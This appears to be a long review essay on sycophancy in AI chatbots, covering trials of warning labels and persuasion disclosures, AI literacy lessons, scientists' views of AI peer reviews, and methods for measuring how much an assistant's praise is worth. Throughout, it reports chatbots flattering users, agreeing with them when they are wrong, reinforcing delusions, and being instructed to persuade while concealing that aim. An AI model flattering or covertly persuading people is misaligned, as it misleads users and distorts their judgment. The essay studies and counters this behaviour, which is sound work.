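Ibrahim and colleagues decided before collecting data to count a warning as ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more. They tested two sycophancy warnings on two measures of influence, and only one of the four results met that standard, the effect of the longer warning on willingness to make amends. The other three intervals extend to benefits of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20, so the trial doesn't exclude a small benefit.

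The gap between trust and influence is also less clear than the significance tests suggest. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 and people's sense of being right fell by 0.08 or 0.09. These drops are nearly the same size, though only the first is statistically significant. The evidence for a gap is better for willingness to make amends, which hardly changed.

The share of sycophancy's influence that the warnings removed is also hard to estimate, because the trial had no balanced chatbot for comparison. In the similar experiment by Cheng and her colleagues, people's sense of being right differed by 1.03 points between an approving and a disapproving chatbot. If half of this gap, about 0.5 points, came from the approval, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, sycophancy's effect would be 0.33 standard deviations. The measured reduction of 0.08 would be about a quarter of that effect,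 but the interval also allows for no reduction at all or for one of 0.19, which would be more than half.

The result is even weaker evidence about the role of perceived objectivity, because the warning lowered it by only 0.11 standard deviations. If a drop of one standard deviation in perceived objectivity reduced people's sense of being right by 0.3 standard deviations, a drop of 0.11 would reduce it by 0.03. A trial would need about 17,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and this one had about 650. Even if people's judgments of themselves fell as much as their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, a trial of this size would detect the change only about half of the time. The trial shows that this banner is a poor safeguard, but it leaves open whether people would be less easily persuaded by a chatbot they considered biased.

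Participants who fully believed the warning should have changed their minds much more. In the example at the start, praise from a supposedly neutral assessor raised the researcher's belief in her idea from 20% to 50%. Suppose a warning convinces her that there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is sycophantic and praises 95% of good ideas and 85% of bad ones. She should now expect praise for 87.5% of good ideas and 52.5% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.67, and the same praise raises her belief to only 29%. Even if she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the chatbot is sycophantic, her belief should rise to only 39%. A vague warning can therefore justify a large correction. Either the participants had already allowed for sycophancy before they saw the banner, or they accepted that chatbots flatter people but didn't apply this to the reply in front of them.

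### Warnings about chatbots told to persuade

Warnings have worked better when the chatbot was trying to change people's minds. The theory behind them is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives how others try to influence them. When they recognise that a remark is meant to influence them, they look for flaws in it and argue back, whereas they might otherwise have taken it as information.

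Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this rule in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the week before it took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6. The chatbot had instructions to win their support with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. One group saw no label. Another saw the EU's "AI generated" badge on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. The third saw the same badge, a notice that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the position it would argue for, and the main part of those instructions word for word.

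Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The AI label made no meaningful difference, presumably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% in every group knew this afterwards, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The full disclosure cut persuasion by about half. It also made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them (d = 0.49) and more inclined to argue back, but not significantly angrier. In the transcripts, 15.5% of this group openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in the other groups.

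About a fifth of the people who saw the full disclosure didn't remember it correctly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.7 points across the whole group and by 8.6 points among people who remembered it correctly.

Even a much more general warning seems to help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. People discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The model argued against each person's first answer, or in a random direction if that answer was near the middle of the scale. Before the discussion, some people read a warning that language models make honest mistakes but can also have "motives beyond just providing accurate information". It added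 that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present only one side of an issue.

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference. On a 100-point scale, trust in generative AI fell only 0.8 points more among people who read a warning than among those who didn't, which was not statistically significant.

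The "about half" estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. In raw points, the combined reduction was 2.06 and the average shift without a warning was 8.42, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. The two calculations probably weight the experiments differently. But some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and here the milder answer usually counted as agreeing with the model. A warning can't prevent that, so it could reduce real persuasion by more than a quarter.

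### Trust and influence can move separately

Taken at face value, these trials separate trust from influence in both directions:

| Trial | What the chatbot did | What people read | Opinion of AI | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the user's side | It may agree with you when you are wrong | Trust in this chatbot fell slightly | No reliable change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | It has instructions to change your opinion | This chatbot seemed colder and more manipulative | Fell by about half |
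| Orchinik and Rand | Argued mostly against the user's view | Models can have motives and may be told to persuade | No significant change in trust in AI generally | Fell by a quarter to a half |

The sycophancy warning lowered trust but did not reliably lower influence. After the warning about motives, people were influenced less, though their trust did not fall significantly. If warnings worked mainly by making people trust the source less, trust and influence should have fallen together. This is a problem for any explanation in which people first decide how neutral a chatbot is and then believe it accordingly.

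However, the trials measured different kinds of trust. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used, while Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general. Someone who learns that a campaign can turn a chatbot into an advocate may distrust that chatbot and still trust the assistant she uses at work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also asked about the chatbot itself, and people who had seen its instructions rated it 5 points colder out of 100 (d = −0.22) and more manipulative (d = 0.36). The finding that influence can fall while trust stays the same therefore applies only to trust in AI as a whole.

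A worse opinion of the chatbot doesn't seem to reduce its influence by a fixed amount. In the British trial, warmth towards the chatbot fell by 0.22 standard deviations and persuasion fell by 0.25. In the sycophancy trial, trust in the chatbot's integrity fell by a similar 0.18, but people's sense of being right fell by only 0.08. The comparison is rough because warmth and trust in integrity are different measures.

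Differences in precision may partly explain why the American results differ from those of the sycophancy trial. Political attitudes in the British trial had a standard deviation of about 26 points. If the American ones were similar, a reduction of 2.06 points is about 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the non-significant change in people's sense of being right. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they asked for people's opinions before and after the conversation, which removes most of the variation between individuals, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared opinions only afterwards. Precision can't explain the British result, because 0.25 is larger than any benefit within the sycophancy trial's confidence intervals.

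### Why one warning might work better than another

The clearest difference in wording is that the successful warnings attributed a motive to the chatbot, while the sycophancy banner described a tendency to agree without giving a reason for it. The no-motive view predicts that a warning works only if it gives such a reason. This fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's earlier finding that linking ChatGPT to the reader's political opponents reduced persuasion more than a general notice about bias did. Outside politics, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly found that writers relied less on an AI after learning that it might hold values of its own.

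Praise from a chatbot that agrees with everyone is worthless whatever its reasons, so the sycophancy banner already contained the relevant fact. Orchinik and Rand's warning named a motive but also stated that a model may show only one side of an issue. If praise persuades because it looks like evidence, that statement could have produced the warning's effect by prompting people to think about what the model had left out. The British disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't tell which part mattered.

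Another possibility is that people heed a warning when it helps them keep their opinion. Someone who favours strict zoning and hears a chatbot argue against it has good reason to welcome a warning that the chatbot may be manipulating her, because it lets her keep her view. But if a chatbot has just told her she was right to shout at her brother, taking the warning seriously means giving up that reassurance. In support of this idea, Ibrahim and colleagues report that *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. Warnings did work against chatbots that argued with people about politics, so the subject alone can't explain why they fail against chatbots that agree.

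The British trial offers only limited evidence on this question. The researchers assigned positions at random, and average support beforehand was about 50 out of 100, so many people heard arguments for something they already favoured. The disclosure's effects on anger and on arguing back didn't depend significantly on people's initial support. But those tests didn't cover attitude change, and people are less attached to a policy they mildly approve of than to the wish to have behaved well.

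Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works through feelings that the warning banners didn't change. People who read a warning still felt as understood, validated and cared for as everyone else. Similarly, Chan and Sengupta's shoppers corrected their considered opinion of a flattering store but kept a warmer first reaction to it. On this view, people who read a warning correct their opinion of the chatbot but forget to correct the opinion of themselves that it encouraged. The weakness of this account is that people were asked directly how right they felt and gave a considered answer, which is the kind of response that Chan and Sengupta's shoppers did correct.

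People may also believe the warning but assume that flattery sways only other people, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. A banner is the same for every user and every reply, so it gives nobody a particular reason to think that a given answer is flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compare such warnings with health advice, which people tend to ignore until they feel personally at risk.

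People who come to suspect sycophancy on their own may still be persuaded by it. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who formed extraordinary beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant, thought he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to believe. These are extreme cases and can't show what usually happens. But participants in the banner trial had only eight turns to work out how sycophantic their chatbot was, while the wary user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations had 100 rounds.

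### Whether longer lessons do better

If the banner failed because one sentence is too little, teaching people more should help. Studies of AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it well, have had mixed results. Most of them measured whether people accept wrong answers, not whether they accept praise.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Nineteen pupils first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a short introduction. The first group accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance (d = −0.25). But the first group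 also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the second, a significant difference (d = 0.78).

The lesson therefore made the pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Those who read the short introduction accepted correct answers 1.45 times as often as wrong ones, and those who read the full text only 1.30 times as often. With so few pupils, neither ratio is precise. If the lesson really did reduce acceptance of wrong answers by as much as the experiment observed, the experiment had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that a false sense of understanding makes people rely more on AI. It doesn't fit that explanation well, since the pupils who read the full text relied on ChatGPT less, mostly by accepting fewer of its correct answers.

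*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, reports similar results from two experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Calls to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it. The researcher would make the equivalent mistake if she ignored a chatbot's praise for her best idea as well as its praise for her weak ones. Longer training may avoid this. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop improved how pupils used a language model in a science task, although the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop, so differences between classes could account for some of the improvement.

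People can also learn to ask questions in a way that produces less agreement from an AI assistant. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that covered sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to keep personal assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

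After the specific training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a person's wrong items in exactly the positions that person had chosen (odds ratio 0.26). But it repeated wrong items somewhere in its ranking about as often as before, and final rankings didn't become more accurate. The trial didn't test the effect of a warning itself, because both groups received one. It does show that careful prompting has a limit, since errors in the rankings the chatbot had seen carried over even when people asked for criticism. The researcher would probably do better to describe her idea without revealing that it is hers or that she likes it.

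The most encouraging result comes from a tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which took 141 American adults through the stages of a language model's training. Playing the part of the model, they predicted the next word, imitated example answers, and then chose between two acceptable replies to earn a higher reward, as a model does when it learns from human preferences. A control group of 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then used a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a reason, or recommended a particular hotel.

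The tutorial reduced the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42%. For example, if the chatbot persuaded half of the control group, it would persuade about 37% of those who took the tutorial. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so here too influence fell without an extra loss of trust. People who had taken the tutorial considered the hotel chatbot more ethical than the control group did. However, the result is only just significant (p = 0.045), and the tutorial included examples of manipulation as well as the account of training. None of the three chatbots tried to persuade people with undeserved praise.

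Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, gives a reason such an exercise might work better than a notice. Inoculation theory, developed by the psychologist William McGuire in 1961, compares resistance to persuasion with immunity to disease. People who meet a weakened argument and practise answering it resist the full version better than people who have only heard reasons for their own view. Komissarov argues that a student who has been fooled by an AI is better protected than one who has only heard that AI can be wrong. He bases this on misinformation research and informal observations of his own courses, and says that nobody has yet tested it for AI.

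Inoculation theory also fits sycophancy poorly. Inoculation usually protects an opinion that someone already holds, but a sycophantic chatbot supports that opinion, and the person has to learn to doubt it. One way to adapt the method would be to have people submit a plan they know is bad and watch the chatbot praise it. This would show them that its praise can be unreliable, even when they are the ones receiving it.

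### A motive-naming warning for praise

The trials can't yet show why some warnings work, because the warnings that clearly reduced influence differed from those that failed in two ways. They mentioned a motive rather than a tendency, and they concerned chatbots that argued for a position rather than chatbots that agreed with the user. An experiment could separate the effects of these differences by warning people about motives before a chatbot praises their own work.

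Participants would write a short plan for a project they care about and estimate the chance that independent experts will rank it in the top half. A chatbot would then assess it, giving reasons. The researchers would decide at random whether the assessment is favourable or critical, and which of three notices people read first:

- An unrelated notice of the same length, for example about how the chatbot stores conversations.
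- A tendency: this chatbot praises most plans, including weak ones.
- A motive: the company that made this chatbot wants you to come back, so it trained the chatbot to please you.

Afterwards, participants would estimate their chances again and bet a small sum on the experts' verdict. They would also rate how objective this chatbot was, how much they trusted it and how well it had understood them.

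The notice about a tendency is more useful to a careful reasoner because it describes how the chatbot treats bad plans, which is the missing half of the likelihood ratio. The notice about a motive leaves open whether the training succeeded. If people nevertheless discount praise more after reading about the motive, they are responding to the chatbot's apparent reasons for speaking, as the no-motive view predicts. If both notices lower perceived objectivity a lot and people's estimates still rise as much as before, perceived objectivity can't explain much of the persuasion. That result would favour the view that flattery works whatever its source, or the view that the reasons in the reply convince people.

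The critical assessments would show whether people use warnings selectively. Criticism from a chatbot that tends to flatter should be stronger evidence than usual, so a warned participant should lower her estimate more than an unwarned one. If she uses the warning to dismiss the criticism but still accepts the praise, she is protecting her opinion of her work.

The experiment would need about 1,570 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five, if the researchers measure opinions only once. Also asking for the estimate beforehand could reduce this to about 800, assuming the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7. The researchers could also use the experts' rankings to check whether a warning makes people better at telling deserved praise from undeserved praise, or just makes them doubt all of it, as the Estonian pupils doubted ChatGPT's correct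 answers.

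## Do the findings apply to researchers judging their own ideas?

There is only indirect evidence on whether the findings apply to researchers judging their own ideas. Nearly all the participants in the experiments described so far were online volunteers who judged personal conflicts, political questions or puzzles, and few were judging something they had worked on for months. Thousands of scientists have received AI feedback on their own papers, but researchers have mostly studied it as criticism. No published study seems to have had a chatbot praise scientists' ideas and measured how much their opinion of those ideas rose, whether or not it also varied the stated source of the praise.

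### What scientists think of AI reviews

The largest comparison comes from AAAI-26, a major artificial intelligence conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points they hadn't considered (by 0.61). They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and made too much of minor issues.

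In 320 written comments, the AI's consistency and relative objectivity were among the five most common reasons these scientists gave for praising its reviews. The most common complaint was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, and those are the qualities the researcher is asking about.

Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. They may have been more easily impressed by comments on their own work, but a simpler explanation is that rejected authors had reason to resent the human reviewers but not the AI. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, and authors whose papers failed in the first phase received the survey along with the rejection. The survey was also voluntary, and the AI and human reviews said different things, so its results can't isolate the label's effect. Even the effect of labels on papers is largely unstudied.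 *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports finding no study of whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

Of the committee members' responses, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed the person's evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. Experiments that recorded behaviour found somewhat more influence. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that in a randomised study at another AI conference, 26.6% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews revised them. Reviewers who got feedback were about 17 percentage points more likely to revise than those who didn't.

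*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. The researchers randomly chose half of 31,020 new preprints and emailed their authors AI feedback. Over the next month, these authors posted 12.55% more revisions than the control group, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers, although many may never have opened the email. The control group got no email, so a bare reminder might have had some of the same effect. These trials show that scientists sometimes act on AI criticism, but not whether they believe AI praise.

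### Reasons to expect researchers to be harder to persuade

Scientists routinely criticise each other's work, and many know roughly how developers train chatbots. That knowledge might help, as the tutorial by Fan and colleagues seemed to. But many students in *Invisible Saboteurs* knew that chatbots can be too agreeable and still didn't notice it while working.

The best evidence that expertise matters comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. In most of their experiments, people made a numerical estimate, saw someone else's estimate and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

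weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, then read advice and could revise their estimates. They moved 45% of the way toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told the same advice came from other people (d = 0.42). This is a clearer advantage for a machine label than any found in the chatbot studies described earlier. But the question had a correct numerical answer, and people may have thought the algorithm was better at arithmetic rather than more neutral.

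The preference for algorithmic advice seemed to disappear among experts. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks, three of them forecasts about business or world politics, to 70 national security professionals and 301 online workers. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and much less to advice overall than the online workers did (d = 0.60). Discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate, since online workers given the algorithm's advice made better forecasts than professionals given the same advice.

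If scientists resemble these professionals, a machine label should add little to the praise they receive. In the preprint trial, AI feedback also had no detectable effect on revisions by senior or highly cited authors, while junior and less cited authors posted about 19% to 20% more revisions. But a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, and senior authors may ignore more email.

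A bigger problem with applying these results to praise is that the professionals ignored advice that differed from their own opinion. A researcher who likes her idea can accept a compliment without changing her mind. Stubborn confidence in her own judgment gives her no reason to resist a chatbot's praise, even though it should make her resist its criticism.

### Reasons to expect them to be just as easy to persuade

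People give extra weight to their own judgment even before they have made it. Logg and colleagues told 403 people that they would estimate how a US state ranked for air travel, and that their pay would depend on accuracy. Before making any estimate, people chose whose answer would count. Among those choosing between a statistical model's answer and another participant's, 88% chose the model's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. If people favour an estimate they haven't made yet, a researcher probably favours an idea she has developed for a year, and she will want to believe whoever praises it.

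A researcher also gets little chance to learn that the praise was wrong. A student who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a program sees the program fail within minutes. A research idea may take years to succeed or fail, and by then the researcher may have forgotten the chatbot's praise and the company may have replaced the model. She never learns what would have become of the ideas she dropped. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) also reports that scientists' evaluations of research ideas change over time, so her own standard isn't fixed either.

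Chatbots also tend to answer a scientist in the style of a referee, with strengths, weaknesses and suggested controls. Participants in Sun and Wang's study found agreement more authentic when its tone was neutral, and a technical tone may have the same effect on someone who reads reviews every week. But a reply that reads like a review can be far more lenient than a human reviewer. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, human reviewers rejected 73% of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that three language models gave papers higher scores than human reviewers did, even after matching the reviews on their overall recommendation. Both comparisons probably involve models that companies have since replaced.

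Finally, expertise in sycophancy doesn't guarantee good intuitions about it, so a scientist who has read about it could wrongly assume that it sways only other people. When Logg and colleagues asked 199 researchers to predict the result of one of their experiments, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice, but people preferred the algorithm's. Most of the experts in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey were similarly wrong about sycophantic chatbots.

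The arguments that experts resist AI advice mostly concern advice that contradicts them, while the arguments that experts are susceptible concern approval of something they made. Researchers whose ideas are praised by an AI are in the second situation. They would be unwise to assume that scientific training protects them, although nobody has measured how much it does.

### Measuring what an assistant's praise is worth

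She doesn't have to settle that question to correct for the praise. She can estimate the assistant's likelihood ratio by testing it on ideas whose outcomes she already knows:

1. List past ideas that succeeded and past ideas that failed, from her own work or her group's. Decide first what counts as success, for instance that the main prediction held up.
2. Find the description of each idea that somebody wrote before the result came in. A summary written later will usually give the outcome away.
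3. Submit each description in a new conversation, with memory and web search switched off, using the wording she would use for a new idea.
4. Decide what counts as praise before reading the replies, such as a clear recommendation to go ahead. A colleague who doesn't know the outcomes should do the counting.
5. Divide the share of successes that the assistant praised by the share of failures that it praised.

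The count should include all praise, whether or not the idea deserved it. A rubric for excessive praise, like the one from Vennemeyer et al., can help the colleague recognise strong praise because it includes entries such as overstating originality or importance. He would have to ignore the parts about whether the praise was warranted.

Suppose the assistant praises 10 of 10 ideas that succeed and 9 of 10 that fail. The likelihood ratio is 1.00 ÷ 0.90, or 1.11. If one in five of the researcher's ideas is good, praise should raise her confidence that a new idea is good from 20% to about 22%, so it is nearly useless as evidence.

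With only twenty cases, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the assistant's praise might be slight evidence against an idea or modest evidence for it. At the top of that range, praise would raise her belief from 20% to 30%. Even this small test is therefore enough to reject the neutral assessor she had imagined, whose ratio was 4. With 100 successes and 100 failures in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 1.06 and 1.21. Few people have 200 old ideas with clear outcomes, but a department could pool its members' ideas.

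She should be more careful about what the test implies for criticism. The assistant withheld praise only once, from an idea that failed. Taken literally, this gives a ratio of zero, which means that any idea the assistant doesn't praise is certain to fail. One reply is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

The ophthalmology figures allow a similar calculation on real manuscripts, with the human decisions as the standard. ChatGPT rejected 6 of the 300 manuscripts, and human reviewers rejected 220. If all 6 were among those 220, which is the best case for ChatGPT, it passed every manuscript that the humans passed and 214 of the 220 that they rejected. Its pass rate for the first group was then only 1.03 times its pass rate for the second.

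A yes-or-no verdict can hide information that a score would reveal, because an assistant that praises every paper may still score good ones higher. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing would give 0.5. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.78 for an AI review system. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviews of 8,015 conference papers reached 0.71 and human reviews of the same papers reached 0.82. Part of the human advantage may exist because the people who made the decisions had read the human reviews. Both AI figures are well above chance. The researcher could therefore ask the assistant to score her past ideas out of 100 and check whether her successes scored higher than her failures, or give it two old ideas at a time and ask which is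 stronger.

The outcomes may also be in the model's training data. Successful ideas tend to be published and failed ones tend not to be, so a model could praise the successes because its training data covers them. That would make the ratio look better than it will be for a new idea. The safest cases are those whose results came out after the model's training ended. *How do authors want to use AI for review?* describes a comparison of AI and human reviews that took this precaution, using only manuscripts whose reviews were not yet public at the training cutoff. Journals can find failures more easily than individual scientists can. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, tested AI reviews on 20 manuscripts that a cardiology journal had accepted and 20 that it had rejected. But editors also reject sound work that they find dull, so a rejected manuscript isn't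 necessarily wrong.

### Asking instead of telling

The wording of a request affects how much flattery it gets, so a researcher may be able to get less by rewording it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into ten assertions. The assertions varied in certainty, in whether they used the first or third person, and in whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each version ten times. Two language models then scored every answer for sycophancy from 0 to 15, adding up five features that included flattery and excessive agreement.

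Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points if that refers to the 15-point scale. At least half of all answers scored 0 or 1, so a minority of very sycophantic ones may account for much of the gap. The paper's statistical model also gives the size of each effect as a coefficient. Raising e to the difference between two coefficients shows how much a change in wording multiplies the odds of a higher sycophancy score:

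| Change in wording | Coefficients | Odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| From a question to an assertion of any kind | −2.93 → 0.59 | × 34 |
| From a plain statement to a belief ("I believe that…") | −0.14 → 0.72 | × 2.4 |
| From a belief to a conviction ("I am convinced that…") | 0.72 → 0.82 | × 1.1 |
| From third person ("The user believes…") to first person | 0.66 → 0.88 | × 1.2 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from asking a question. Convictions drew more sycophancy than beliefs, and first-person statements drew more than third-person ones, but both differences are small.

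Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy towards people who make assertions. When a separate model rewrote the assertion as a question before the assistant saw it, the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by about 81%. Telling the assistant to do the rewriting itself cut the odds by 62%, and telling it not to be sycophantic cut them by 46%. In a summary for the public, the UK AI Security Institute advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. A researcher could ask "Would this design detect the effect?" instead of saying "I'm convinced this design will work."

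None of the 40 questions concerned a research idea, and two of the three models were already old when the paper appeared. A test of newer models suggests that some ways of asking are more informative than others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and asked each question about both options. On average, the models said yes 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?", 48% to "Is Luna the better choice?" and 31% when the question also named the other option. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 84%, 61% and 39%. "Should I run this experiment?" may therefore get a yes for almost any sensible plan, and a comparison with a rival plan should be more informative.

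Parikh's results on certainty are less consistent than those of Dubois and colleagues. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average, when "I've settled on Luna" came before the question. But adding "right?" made many newer models agree less than a neutral question did. Nearly all of them agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", so sounding unsure evidently doesn't protect against undue agreement.

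If a researcher mentions her expertise, the assistant's answer probably changes little. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models factual questions and a user's suggested answer. Whether users called themselves experts or novices changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Presenting a wrong answer as the shared view of the user and the model, by asking "What do we think the answer is?", cut accuracy from 57% to 28%.

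### What better wording can't fix

A less flattering answer isn't necessarily more accurate. The experiments by Dubois and colleagues used questions with no correct answer, so they couldn't test accuracy, which the researchers list among the things still to check. Leaving out an opinion can even make the answer less accurate when the opinion is right. Every model that Seo and colleagues tested was more accurate when the user suggested the correct answer than when the user made no suggestion.

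An assistant can also become too negative. *SWAY* (2026) found that instructions against sycophancy had no effect on some models or made them worse, while Claude Haiku, which already leaned against the user's view, leaned further against it. A researcher can check for either bias by arguing both sides in separate conversations, as in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026). If the assistant agrees both that an experiment will work and that it won't, the researcher can't treat its agreement as evidence about the experiment.

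Better wording also can't give an assistant knowledge that it lacks. Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers and counted how many an AI review caught. A review from a single prompt, which is closest to what the researcher would use, caught 61% of the errors in correctness but only 26% of those concerning a paper's significance. The conference's own system, which reviewed each paper in several stages, caught 45%. If a single-prompt review raises no problem with significance, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Even if the assistant never raised such a problem by mistake, its silence would be at most 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74) as likely when there is no problem as when there is one.

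A harsher assistant may be no better at telling good ideas from bad. Suppose new wording makes the assistant in the earlier example praise 20% of good ideas and 18% of bad ones, instead of 100% and 90%. It now sounds more like a demanding referee, but the likelihood ratio of its praise is still 1.11. Its criticism is also nearly uninformative now, because it criticises 80% of good ideas and 82% of bad ones. To learn whether new wording helped, the researcher would have to repeat the test on her old ideas, and do so again whenever she changes the wording or the company changes the model.
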